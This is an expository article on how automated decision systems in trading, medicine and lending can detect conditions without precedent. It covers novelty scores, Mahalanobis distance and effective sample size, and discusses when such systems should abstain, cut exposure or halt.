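# When automated decision systems should stop: abstaining and halting in conditions without precedent

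## What it means for conditions to have no precedent

Automated decision systems grant loans, trade securities, steer vehicles and sort patients by extrapolating from past cases. A bank's model, for example, approves an applicant because similar borrowers repaid their loans. This works when the record contains cases like the present one. Markets, epidemics and roads sometimes produce conditions unlike any in the record, and a system not designed to handle them will issue a decision anyway. Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and engineers have each studied how to detect such conditions and whether the system should then skip a case, take less risk or stop entirely.

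Vaz (2026), in *When the model should say 'I don't know'*, describes a small instance from cryptocurrency trading. Vaz, a developer, ran a trading agent built on a hidden Markov model, a statistical model which assumes that the market is always in one of a few unobserved states and infers from the day's figures which one it is. This model had three: bull, sideways and bear. Suppose a day arrives on which prices swing four times as widely as their 90-day average and volume reaches ten times its normal level, far outside anything in the training data. The model still returns something like "bull, 73 per cent". (Vaz offers the figure as an illustration and not as a logged trade.)

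The cause is the formula that turns measurements into probabilities:

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{\pi_k\,p(x\mid k)}{\pi_1\,p(x\mid 1)+\pi_2\,p(x\mid 2)+\pi_3\,p(x\mid 3)}$$

Here $x$ stands for today's measurements, $\pi_k$ for the probability of state $k$ before the model takes them into account, and $p(x\mid k)$ for how probable such measurements are in state $k$. On the wild day all three values of $p(x\mid k)$ are tiny. The division makes the three resulting probabilities add up to one and keeps only the ratios between these values, so the result doesn't show how small the denominator was, which was the only sign of trouble. With the bell-shaped (Gaussian) densities in Vaz's model, the ratios usually become more uneven as the measurements become more extreme, because the density of the most spread-out state falls most slowly. A wilder day would therefore tend to push the 73 per cent towards 100.

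Three-state market models are common. *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* (2025) fixes the number of states at three (stable, neutral and crisis), citing earlier economic literature for the choice. One of its fitted states covers both the 1973–74 oil crisis and the 2008 financial crisis, which a trader might want to treat differently.

The problem is also old. In the early 1990s Smyth, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, monitored a spacecraft-tracking antenna in California with a neural network that recognised normal operation and three known faults. During one test the sensors picked up large transients of unknown origin, and the network classified them as one of the known faults. A second version, with a fifth state for "unknown", classified them as unknown. To add this state, somebody must specify in advance what data of unknown origin look like,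 a task Smyth calls "basically ill-posed". Vaz's fix was cruder. If any measurement lies more than five standard deviations from its training average, the agent outputs a fourth label that sets the position to zero. Vaz had not yet measured how this affected returns.

Neural networks can fail in the same direction without any explicit list of market states. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and block negative ones. It proves that, under a mild condition, as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the network's stated confidence in some class approaches 100 per cent. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers therefore misses these inputs. Radial basis function networks avoid this fault because their outputs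 depend on distance to stored training points, and far from the data they give the classes nearly equal probabilities. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) objects that the evidence for overconfidence comes from simple low-dimensional examples, and that magnified inputs have no real counterpart in tasks such as image recognition. The objection about magnified inputs applies less to finance, where volume has no fixed ceiling and a panic produces more or less this kind of input.

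### Precedent, support and two kinds of shift

A *precedent* (or analogue) is a past case close enough to the present one, on the features that matter, for its outcome to inform today's decision. For a lender, it might be an earlier borrower with similar income, debts and employment. The choice of features matters because a month can have many precedents on one feature and almost none on another. *Economic state classification and portfolio optimisation with application to stagflationary environments* (2022) compares economic periods one feature at a time. In its comparison, the 1970s are the most anomalous period for inflation, while the 2008 crisis and the COVID-19 crash are the outliers for the share returns of different countries.

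The *support* is the region of possible inputs in which the past data contain cases. If a hospital model learned only from adults, a six-year-old lies outside it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the formal definition, under which a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood around it, however small, has positive probability. Applied literally, this definition gives an operator little help, because a bell curve gives positive probability to every neighbourhood on the line, so nothing falls outside its support, while a finite archive has gaps everywhere. In practice, somebody has to decide how close to the past data an input must be to count as inside the support, usually with a novelty score, which measures how far a new input lies from those data.

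*Distribution shift* is any difference between the conditions a system learned from and those it now operates in. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs, $P(X)$, changes while the link from inputs $X$ to the outcome $Y$, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and now works at night. In *concept shift*, the link itself changes. A hotel worker's loan application can be identical in the month before a pandemic starts and the month after, yet carry a very different risk of default. Textbook definitions of concept shift, such as the one in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), hold $P(X)$ fixed, but real shocks often change both $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ at once.

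### Three situations and the signals they need

Conditions without precedent differ from ambiguous ones. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) distinguishes *ambiguity rejection*, which declines cases near the boundary between two classes, from *novelty rejection*, which declines cases far from the training data. A day halfway between bull and bear is ambiguous, but the archive may hold hundreds like it. Stated confidence is a reasonable guide to ambiguity but a poor guide to novelty, as the three-state model shows.

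Even among unprecedented or barely precedented conditions, no single signal covers everything.

Some states are rare but have a few precedents in the archive, as market crashes do. The link from inputs to outcomes is defined in these states, and the system can estimate it, but only poorly. A measure of distance to the nearest past case may not flag the problem, because a similar case exists. The useful signal is how much evidence supports the estimate, including whether it comes from four hundred days or four, and whether those four days belong to one episode.

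Past data determine the link between inputs and outcomes only in regions where past inputs had positive probability, called the support. Outside the support, Chen and Xia point out, any value fits the data equally well. Whether the link has changed there has no defined answer, because there was no old link to compare with, and a longer record of ordinary days does not help. Chen and Xia get around this by matching each new input with nearby old ones and comparing outcomes across the pairs. Their resulting bound on a model's error assumes smoothness, meaning that the model's output and the loss change no faster than some fixed rate as their inputs change. Any extrapolation needs an assumption of this kind. The system needs to measure how far a new input is from the past data.

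**Ordinary inputs whose meaning has changed.** In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used Epic Systems model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) explains that COVID-19 had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A high temperature is an ordinary input in a hospital, so no distance measure would flag it. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, once nurses had reported that there were too many. The same study reports that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so some of the excess alerts may have been correct. It also notes that even accurate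 alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves how little the inputs can reveal in such a case. Suppose a monitor sees only scores that a fixed formula computes from the inputs, and must tell an old regime from a new one, each equally likely. Its best possible balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rates on the two regimes) satisfies

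$$\text{balanced accuracy}\;\le\;\tfrac12\,(1+\delta)$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the distribution of inputs differs between the regimes, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If only the link changes, $\delta$ is 0 and the monitor does no better than a coin toss. The reasoning is short. When the inputs have the same distribution before and after, so does anything computed from them, whether an average, a spread or a running total over many days.

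Sanderink tested both parts of this on image data. When the images were visibly corrupted, pooling the scores of 10,000 images detected the shift with a score of 0.955, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When only the labels changed, the score was exactly 0.500. A model that ranked US technology-related shares provided a less clear example. The average correlation between its ranking and the actual 90-day results fell to about −0.07 in 2021 and to about zero in 2024, with no accompanying signal from volatility. All of the share evidence comes from historical simulation on at most 100 stocks, but the theorem does not depend on it.

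Watching inputs can still help despite the theorem, which applies fully only when the inputs do not change at all. In Michigan, the patients' demographic characteristics had also changed. But watching inputs cannot guarantee that a monitor will detect a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. Detecting such a change reliably requires realised outcomes, which arrive late. A forecast of the next 20 trading days, for example, can only be checked once those days have passed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) acknowledges the same limit for its own method, which tracks how much each input contributes to a model's output.

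### Abstaining, reducing exposure and halting

A system that detects one of these situations can abstain, reduce its exposure or halt. *Abstention* means declining to decide one case, which then goes to a person, a simpler rule or nobody. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built a sepsis model called COMPOSER that labels an unfamiliar patient "indeterminate" and continues to score the others. *Exposure* is how much can be lost if the current decisions are wrong. A system can reduce it while continuing to act, for example by taking smaller positions, granting less credit or driving more slowly. A *halt* stops a whole system or class of decisions until a condition for restarting is met, and leaves things in a *fallback state*, such as a hedged book or a parked car.

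The Michigan shutdown was a halt, and case-by-case abstention probably could not have replaced it. COMPOSER's approach suits a patient whose data look unusual. But when fever no longer indicates what it used to, the scores of all febrile patients are suspect, even though each patient looks normal. Sanderink makes a similar distinction for shares. One rule cuts individual positions by 30 per cent when the model's estimated error on them is unusually high, and another closes the whole strategy based on recent realised results.

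All of these responses have drawbacks, including doing nothing, which is a decision like the others. The cost-based rules that Ruggieri and Pugnana survey assign an explicit penalty to every declined case, and the two describe that penalty as heavily dependent on context. When a sepsis system gives no alert because it has abstained, a busy nurse may assume the patient is fine. A lender that declines every unusual applicant loses good borrowers. In Sanderink's simulation, the rule for closing the trading strategy kept it out of the market on 47.2 per cent of days. Over the full period, the version with the rule had a Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) of 1.877, against 2.730 for the version that always traded, and the worst loss in crisis periods shrank only from 7.4 to 6.7 per cent. A *false halt* means stopping when the system would have done well, and a *missed halt* means carrying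 on when it should have stopped. A rule that makes one rarer will usually make the other more common.

### A running example with three days

The running example is an invented trading system that may hold from 0 to 100 units of a share index. Each evening it compares the day just ended with 1,000 past days, on a few features such as price range, volume and recent returns. It looks up what the index did after each past day, gives the most similar days the most weight, and uses the weighted result to set tomorrow's holding. Real systems work similarly. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) describes one that retrieves a fixed number of the past market states closest to today's and weights the performance of several trading strategies by similarity.

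Day A is ordinary and resembles a large part of the archive. On day B, prices fall steeply on heavy volume, and the day resembles a handful of past days, all from crises. On day C, range and volume exceed anything in the archive, and no past day resembles it.

By default, the system handles all three days in the same way. Some past day is always the nearest, however far away it is, and the weights are rescaled to add up to one, so the average for day C has the same format and number of decimals as the average for day A. The three-state classifier has the same defect in another form. The system needs to count the evidence to handle day B and measure distance to handle day C.

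Suppose the system holds 80 units when day C arrives. If it abstains by sending no order, it still has 80 units at risk in a market it has no basis for judging. If it sells everything, it trades in that same market, perhaps at a terrible price. Its designer has to choose between these in advance, because "abstain" could mean either.

Day A also needs monitoring, because its thousand comparisons are informative only if ordinary days still lead to the same outcomes as before. If that has changed, the day's own figures may not show it, and the first evidence may be a run of wrong forecasts.

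## Measuring the distance between the present and the past

A system that decides from precedents finds them by choosing features, putting them on a common scale, computing a distance from today to every past case and ranking the cases by distance. Weather forecasters have worked this way for decades. *Some analog methods*, part of the documentation for the rainfall-forecasting program AtmoSwing, describes a method that scores each past date by how much its air-pressure map differs from the target day's. The program keeps a set number of dates with the lowest scores and uses the rain that fell on them as the forecast. As in the running example, even the best matches may be poor, so a novelty score has to use the distances and not only the ranking.

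The distance between two days depends on the units used for each feature. Suppose the days have price ranges of 1 and 5 per cent and volumes of 90 and 91 million shares. If volume is measured in millions, the range accounts for most of the distance. If it is measured in thousands, the volume difference becomes 1,000 and the range hardly counts. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation over the archive removes this dependence on units, but it exaggerates changes in features that barely moved in the past. If an interest rate stayed near zero throughout the archive, its standard deviation is tiny, and a modest rise looks enormous. *Conditional Regime Analog Forecasting with Trajectories* (Vercellino, 2026) avoids this by setting a minimum standard deviation. That prevents some needless alarms, though the first rate rise in a decade arguably does lack a precedent in such an archive.

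Vercellino's method, written for market data, can also find no close match and still produce a forecast in the usual form. It describes each day by recent returns over several horizons, gives the day a set of regime labels and looks for past days with the same labels. If too few match, it accepts a partial match, then a merely similar set of labels, and finally uses what followed all past days. A second term favors days with returns similar to today's, with a small constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. When today is very far from every past day, that constant dominates for all of them, so the term is the same for each and cancels out. On day C of the running example, the forecast could therefore be close to a summary of the whole archive. The method reports how much support the labels had, but somebody has to act on those diagnostics.

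### How far away the nearest precedents are

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily weather maps for pairs that resembled each other. Each map gave the heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 points over the Northern Hemisphere. *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021) quotes his finding of "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones". *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, a thesis Lorenz supervised, came to the same result with 100 photographs of flow on the surface of a fluid. Rotating the photographs to get more pairs from them produced no more good matches.

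Huug van den Dool calculated in 1994 that a forecaster would need an archive of about $10^{30}$ years, compared with the universe's age of roughly $10^{10}$ years, to find two patterns of airflow across a hemisphere that match to within observational error.

The calculation behind such figures is short. Let $L$ be the number of independent past cases, and let $d$ be the dimension, meaning the number of independent ways in which cases can differ. Choose the unit of distance so that a ball of radius 1 around today contains the whole archive. The share of cases within a smaller radius $r$ is then about $r^d$, because halving the radius of a disc leaves a quarter of its area, while halving the radius of a ten-dimensional ball leaves less than a thousandth of its volume. The expected number of cases within $r$ is $Lr^d$. Setting this equal to $k$ gives the typical distance to the $k$-th nearest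 case:

$$r_k\approx\left(\frac{k}{L}\right)^{1/d}$$

For a fixed archive, the distance grows like $k^{1/d}$. Platzer and colleagues derive the full probability distribution of $r_k$ and find that this approximation is already satisfactory at $k=2$. Applied to the 1,000 past days of the running example, the formula gives these values:

| Dimensions | Distance to 10th-nearest day | Distance to 100th-nearest day | Past days needed to bring the 10th-nearest within 0.1 |
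|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1 million |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 100 billion |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.89 | $10^{21}$ |

With ten dimensions, even an ordinary day like day A is so far from its precedents that it looks new, as every day does. Its tenth-nearest precedent is 63 per cent of the way to the edge of the archive. The ranking also loses most of its meaning, since the hundredth-nearest day is only about a quarter farther away than the tenth. Lengthening the archive enough to fix this is impractical, because at about 252 trading days a year, a million days take almost 4,000 years.

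The dimension $d$ matters more than the number of features, and it can be far lower. Platzer and colleagues examined five years of hourly winds off Brittany, with two wind components at each of 8,190 grid points. On average, the winds varied in only about 13 independent ways, and the number was mostly between 7 and 19. Features that move together therefore add little to the dimension. A designer can estimate $d$ from the archive by plotting the logarithm of $r_k$ against the logarithm of $k$, which gives a line with slope $1/d$.

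The number of precedents needed also limits how many dimensions the system can use. In an example from the same paper, an archive of 10,000 cases supports ten dimensions if one good analogue is enough, but only six if the forecaster wants 25 equally good ones. $L$ counts only independent cases, and Platzer and colleagues estimate that their roughly 40,000 hours of wind data contain between 1,500 and 3,000 of them. When several analogues were adjacent in time, they kept one, and they excluded any within a day and a half of the target. Without that exclusion, a trading system will often select yesterday as the best precedent for today.

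Extra features can also hide real novelty. Suppose all features are independent, normally distributed and scaled to a standard deviation of one. With two features, the squared distance between two ordinary days averages 4 and has a standard deviation of 4. If one feature jumps to four standard deviations above its mean, the average squared distance to past days rises by 15, almost four times the usual standard deviation. With 50 features, the squared distance between ordinary days averages 100 and has a standard deviation of 20. The same jump adds 15, which is less than one standard deviation and therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

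Forecasters get around the problem by matching the weather over a smaller area. A match within about 900 kilometres of a place is enough for a 12-hour forecast there, and a few decades of data usually contain several good matches. A lender could similarly compare applicants on only the three or four features that best predict repayment, but the system then couldn't detect novelty in the features it had dropped.

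### Ordinary values in an unusual combination

Checking features one at a time misses days on which each value is ordinary but the combination is not. The usual remedy is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis devised in the 1920s and 1930s for studying human skulls. In squared form it is

$$D^2(x)=(x-\mu)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)^{\top}$$

where $x$ is the row of today's features, $\mu$ is their historical average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. As *Permutation invariant Gaussian matrix models for financial correlation matrices* (2023) explains, points at equal Euclidean (straight-line) distance from the average form a sphere, while points at equal Mahalanobis distance generally form an ellipsoid, stretched along the directions in which the data usually vary.

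For two features measured in standard deviations from their averages, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$D^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose price range and volume have a correlation of 0.8, so that wide swings usually come with heavy trading. On one day both are 1.5 standard deviations above average. On another, the range is 1.5 above and the volume 1.5 below, as might happen if buyers had withdrawn and small orders were moving the price a long way. Both days are a Euclidean distance of about 2.1 from the average, and both pass Vaz's check on single measurements. But $D^2$ is 2.5 for the first day and 22.5 for the second. If the features followed a bell curve, about 29 per cent of days would be at least as far out as the first, and about one in 77,000 at least as far out as the second.

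Dividing $D^2$ by the value it would have with no correlations (4.5 on both days) measures how unusual the combination is, separately from the size of the moves. The ratios for the two days are 0.56 and 5. On Friday 26 September 2008, US materials shares fell 2.5 per cent while financial shares rose 3.1 per cent, although the two sectors' correlation over the preceding ten years was 0.57. The ratio across US sectors was 1.9 that day. On the following Monday the S&P 500 fell 8.8 per cent and the ratio was 0.4, presumably because most shares fell together, as they tend to in a crash. One selected weekend proves little about forecasting, but it shows that the size of a move and how unusual the combination is are separate signals.

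The covariance matrix must be estimated from limited data. Ten assets have 45 pairwise correlations, and a hundred have 4,950. With too few days, some combinations of features appear by chance to have almost never varied. The formula divides by that tiny variance, so $D^2$ becomes misleadingly large. A common remedy, *shrinkage*, pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one. *When market boundaries weaken* (2026) applies shrinkage to a matrix estimated from a rolling window of recent days. It also scales each asset's returns by their standard deviation over the full sample, which a live system couldn't do because that sample includes future returns. The scaling would make no difference without shrinkage, because $D^2$ doesn't depend on the units of each feature, but with shrinkage it may leak a little information from later years into the index.

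Distance from the average is also different from distance to the nearest precedent. If half the archive lies near −3 on some feature and half near +3, a day at 0 is exactly average but unlike any day in the archive. Day B is far from the average but close to a handful of past crises. A Mahalanobis distance from the centre would flag both day B and day C, and only a nearest-case distance would tell them apart.

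### Turbulence and relevance in finance

In *Skulls, Financial Turbulence, and Risk Management*, Kritzman and Li (2010) applied the Mahalanobis formula to a set of asset returns instead of skull measurements. Their *turbulence index* rises when returns are extreme or when assets that normally move together diverge. According to a summary by the asset manager Alpha Architect, they found that turbulence usually lasts for weeks and that risky assets return much less in turbulent periods than in calm ones. These findings support using the index to scale exposure.

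The evidence that turbulence predicts returns is more mixed. In US shares between 1975 and 2010, average next-day returns were higher after the 20% of days with the largest moves (measured without correlations) than after other days. Next-day returns were worst after large moves in unusual combinations. Higher returns after large moves are compatible with lower returns during a turbulent period, since much of the loss may come on the days that set off the alarm.

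A single covariance matrix also averages over good times and bad. According to the Alpha Architect summary of monthly returns from 1970 to 2008, the correlation between US and foreign shares was −0.17 when both were more than one standard deviation above their averages. It was +0.76 when both were more than one standard deviation below. An index built on the average correlation therefore mismeasures distance in both cases.

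Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington (2023), in *Relevance-Based Prediction*, use the same distance to select precedents. They predict an outcome as a weighted average of past outcomes, where the weight depends on each past case's *relevance* to today. Write $D^2(a,b)$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance between two cases, $x_i$ for a past case, $x_t$ for today and $\bar x$ for the historical average. Relevance is then

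$$r_{it}=-\tfrac12D^2(x_i,x_t)+\tfrac12\left[D^2(x_i,\bar x)+D^2(x_t,\bar x)\right]$$

The term outside the brackets is *similarity*. The bracketed terms are the *informativeness* of the past case and of today, which increases the further each is from the average. The argument for including informativeness comes from information theory, in which rare observations carry more information than common ones. If the prediction uses every past case, it is identical to that of an ordinary linear regression. The published method usually keeps only the most relevant cases.

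Because of informativeness, a system looking for precedents can give more weight to a more extreme past day than to one identical to today. With one feature, measured in standard deviations from its average, relevance is the product of today's value and the past one. Suppose day B has a value of 4. A past day also at 4 has relevance 16, but a past day at 6, a more severe crisis, has relevance 24. Now suppose day C has a value of 8. The past day at 4 has relevance 32, twice what it had for day B, although it is much farther away. This makes sense if the relationship is a straight line that continues past the edge of the data, because extreme points are the most useful for estimating a line. But on day C nobody knows whether the line continues, so a stopping rule should use only the similarity term.

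The three also propose a measure called *fit*, the squared correlation between the weights and the past outcomes, as a guide to how far to trust a prediction before its result is known. In their simulation of 50 predictions, higher fit went with smaller errors (a correlation of −0.43). Their predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the true outcomes, against 0.54 for linear regression. However, both of the simulated regimes were present in the training data, so the test contained nothing like day C. The formulas suggest that fit would fail on such a day. If today moves twice as far from the average in the same direction, say from four standard deviations to eight, every relevance doubles. The ranking of past cases and the squared correlation don't change, so fit stays just as high.

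### Tools from ecology

Ecologists who predict where a species could live under a future climate face a similar problem, since some future climates have no modern counterpart. In 2010 Jane Elith, Michael Kearney and Steven Phillips introduced the *multivariate environmental similarity surface*, which scores each place feature by feature. A value at the median of the reference data scores 100. The score falls to zero at the edge of the observed range and turns negative beyond it, in proportion to the distance from the edge. The place's overall score is its lowest feature score. If volume in the archive ran from 1 to 5 times normal and today it is 10 times normal, the score for volume is $100\times(5-10)/(5-1)=-125$.

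The surface shows the operator which feature caused the alarm, which a single Mahalanobis figure doesn't. But it doesn't account for combinations of features. If both features followed a bell curve, the day with a wide range and thin volume would score about 13 on each, inside the observed range. The surface also raises more alarms as the number of features grows. With 1,000 past days, an ordinary new day has a chance of about 0.2 per cent of setting a record high or low on any one feature. With 50 independent features, roughly one ordinary day in ten sets a record on at least one.

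The *area of applicability*, which Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed in 2021, uses a new case's distance to the nearest training case, divided by the average distance between training cases. It gives more weight to features on which the model relies, so that irrelevant features don't obscure differences in the important ones. The cut-off is set using cross-validation, in which a modeller repeatedly tests the model on a part of the data held back from training. The cut-off depends on how far training cases usually lie from their nearest neighbours in other parts of the data. Within it, the error measured in cross-validation should still roughly apply, so an alarm means that it may not. But the weights come from past data. If a model never needed a feature such as bank funding costs in calm years, a jump in that feature will barely change the measured distance.

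### Scores computed inside neural networks

Distances between raw images or texts are poor measures of novelty, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes almost every number in it. Researchers therefore usually compute novelty scores from a network's outputs or from its internal features, the lists of numbers its layers produce on the way to an answer. In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a baseline that treats a low top probability from the softmax (the last step, which turns scores into probabilities) as a sign of an unfamiliar input. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the internal features of each class and measured an input's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest one.

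No method was best across all the tests in OpenOOD v1.5, a public benchmark from 2023. Detectors also did much worse on unfamiliar images that resembled the training classes than on entirely different ones.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argue that the problem lies in what a network learns, not just in the choice of score. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns features that distinguish the two, but its training does not require it to represent what makes an aeroplane different from both. It can therefore represent an aeroplane much as it represents a cat. In their experiments, the problem persisted with bigger models, more data and combinations of several scores. A network trained to predict the next day's index could likewise fail to represent what is new about today, if that feature never helped with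 the prediction before.

Results on large batches can also mislead. A system that records one new day each evening would need about 40 years to collect a batch as large as the one in Sanderink's test on corrupted images.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Turning a distance into an alarm requires a threshold. If two features follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 13.8 on $D^2$ should give one alarm in 1,000 ordinary days, or about one every four years. Daily market data have heavier tails. If the features instead follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a rough but common stand-in for share returns, the same threshold gives an alarm about every 57 days. A day at least as extreme as the wide-range, thin-volume day, which had a $D^2$ of 22.5, would then occur about once in 114 days instead of once in 77,000.

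It's safer to take the threshold from the archive, by scoring each past day against the others (leaving out its neighbours in time) and picking a high percentile of the scores. This doesn't assume a bell curve, but very high percentiles are hard to estimate. In an archive of 1,000 days, the 99.9th percentile depends on one or two days. The 99th percentile is easier to estimate, but it produces two or three false alarms a year even if nothing has changed. If a day truly without precedent comes once in 2,000 trading days and the detector never misses one, there will be about 20 false alarms for each real one. The false alarms also tend to cluster, because turbulent days often follow one another.

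Some designers accept frequent alarms and attach a mild response to them. *Geometric turbulence* (2026) describes a strategy that tracks a smoothed measure of how fast the covariances between shares are changing. It halves its share holdings whenever this measure is more than 1.5 standard deviations above its average over the last 252 trading days. If the measure were normally distributed, this would happen on about 17 trading days a year.

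This moving average also adapts to a crisis. Suppose a score normally averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the alarm level is 1.75. A crisis then raises the average to 3 for half of the window. The window's average is now 2 and its standard deviation is about 1.1, which raises the alarm level to near 3.7. Most days no longer trigger the alarm, even though the market is as turbulent as it was on the first day of the crisis. A fixed reference period avoids this, but it will keep raising alarms for years if the market has permanently changed.

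### Changes in the link from inputs to outcomes

Sanderink's theorem applies to all these scores, whatever their formula or threshold, so none of them can detect a change that affects only the link. Suppose that ordinary days with rising volume used to precede a rise in the index 60 per cent of the time and now do so 40 per cent of the time. Day A still has hundreds of close neighbours, but a forecast based on them would now be wrong more often than right. Better features help only if at least one of them changes along with whatever changed the link.

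A novelty score based on distance can also drop too early. Once day C enters the archive, the next wild day has a near neighbour and its score falls, even though the outcome of day C may still be weeks away. Vercellino's method uses only past days with known outcomes as analogues, and a novelty score should be limited to those days too. Otherwise it may return to normal within days, before the system has any data on what such conditions lead to.

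## Effective sample size: how many past cases still count

Day B of the running example has close precedents, but so few that their average can be wrong by chance alone. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an estimate as precise as the unequally weighted ones in use. The system's 1,000 past days can have an effective sample size of 521 or 11, for example.

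### The formula and where it comes from

Suppose that the past outcomes $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that the system sets their weights $w_i$ without looking at the outcomes. Multiplying an outcome by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The variance of the weighted mean is therefore

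$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_iY_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)=\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

A plain average of $m$ outcomes has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective sample size:

$$n_e=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ if all weights are equal and 1 if a single case has all the weight. It also equals $n/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For a given $n$, it depends only on how uneven the weights are, so multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change it.

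Survey statisticians usually credit the formula to Leslie Kish, who used it to calculate how much precision a survey loses when some respondents count for more than others. Simulation researchers usually cite a 1992 report by Kong on *importance sampling*, which estimates an average under one distribution using cases drawn from another, weighting each case by the ratio of the two probability densities. Forecasting from precedents is similar, since the cases come from the past and the question is about the present.

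Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives an example of how far weighting can reduce the effective sample size. A software project has ten tasks and should take 15 days. Owen lets the task times vary at random and asks how likely the project is to take more than 70 days, which happened in only 2 of 10,000 ordinary simulations. To get more long delays, he makes every task four times longer on average and uses weights to correct for the change. The 10,000 weighted simulations have an effective sample size of only 4.9, and one of them has 43 per cent of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date works much better, giving an effective sample size of 7,470 from 200,000 simulations.

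### Days A and B

On day A, the system gives 400 similar past days a weight of 1 each and the other 600 a weight of 0.1 each. The weights add up to 460 and their squares to 406, so $n_e=460^2/406\approx521$. On day B, two past days get a weight of 0.8 each, eight get 0.2 and the remaining 990 get 0.001. The weights add up to 4.19 and their squares to about 1.601, so $n_e\approx11$.

If returns after days like A have a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the forecast for day A has a standard error of about 0.04 per cent. Returns vary more in a crisis. If returns after days like B have a standard deviation of 3 per cent, the forecast for day B has a standard error of about 0.9 per cent, so the system can hardly distinguish an expected fall of 1 per cent from no change.

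Even an effective size of 11 overstates the relevant evidence. The ten crisis days alone have an effective size of 6.4, and the rest comes from the 990 ordinary days, which hold 24 per cent of the weight. Suppose the index fell by 1 per cent on average after the crisis days and rose by 0.05 per cent after the ordinary ones. The forecast is then a fall of 0.75 per cent. Adding the ordinary days has made the forecast more precise but biased it towards the ordinary-day average, and the effective size reflects only the gain in precision.

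### Day C and the total weight

A system can also get its weights from a classifier trained to tell past cases from present ones, as *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) describes. If both groups count equally in training and the classifier gives a past case a probability $\eta$ of belonging to the present, that case's weight is $\eta/(1-\eta)$. A case that could equally well belong to either group has $\eta=0.5$ and a weight of 1. A probability very close to 1 would produce a very large weight, so a designer may clip the probabilities, say at 0.01 and 0.99.

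Suppose the system trains such a classifier on day C, using readings taken throughout the day as its examples of the present. Nothing in the archive looks like them, so the classifier separates the two groups perfectly and gives every past day a probability near zero. Clipping raises each probability to 0.01, so each past day gets a weight of $0.01/0.99\approx0.0101$. Since the weights are equal, the formula returns 1,000. On this measure, day C, which has no precedents, has almost twice as much evidence as the ordinary day.

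The system therefore also needs to track the *total weight*, the sum of the similarity weights before rescaling. On day C it is 10.1, far below day A's 460 but above day B's 4.19, because clipping prevents it from falling any lower. Dividing each total by the weight that an identical past day would get makes totals from different methods comparable. That weight is 1 for the similarity weights of days A and B and $0.99/0.01=99$ for the classifier, so on day C all 1,000 past days together count for about a tenth of one identical day.

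| Day | Effective sample size | Total weight | Total weight, in identical days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 521 | 460 | 460 |
| B | 11 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| C | 1,000 | 10.1 | 0.10 |

Weights that estimate a density ratio can also be checked by their average over the past cases, which should be close to 1 if the archive covers all the conditions that now occur. If 30 per cent of present cases lie outside the support, the average should be about 0.7. On day C the average is 0.0101, the value that clipping imposes. The check is noisy when a few rare cases should have very large weights, because a sample that misses them will also have a low average.

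Some methods remove this signal. Kernel mean matching, which Laghuvarapu and colleagues use instead of a classifier, weights the past cases so that they match the present ones on a large set of averages. It also caps each weight and keeps their average near 1, so the total weight is close to $n$ even on a day like C. The designer then has to check how much mismatch remains after matching.

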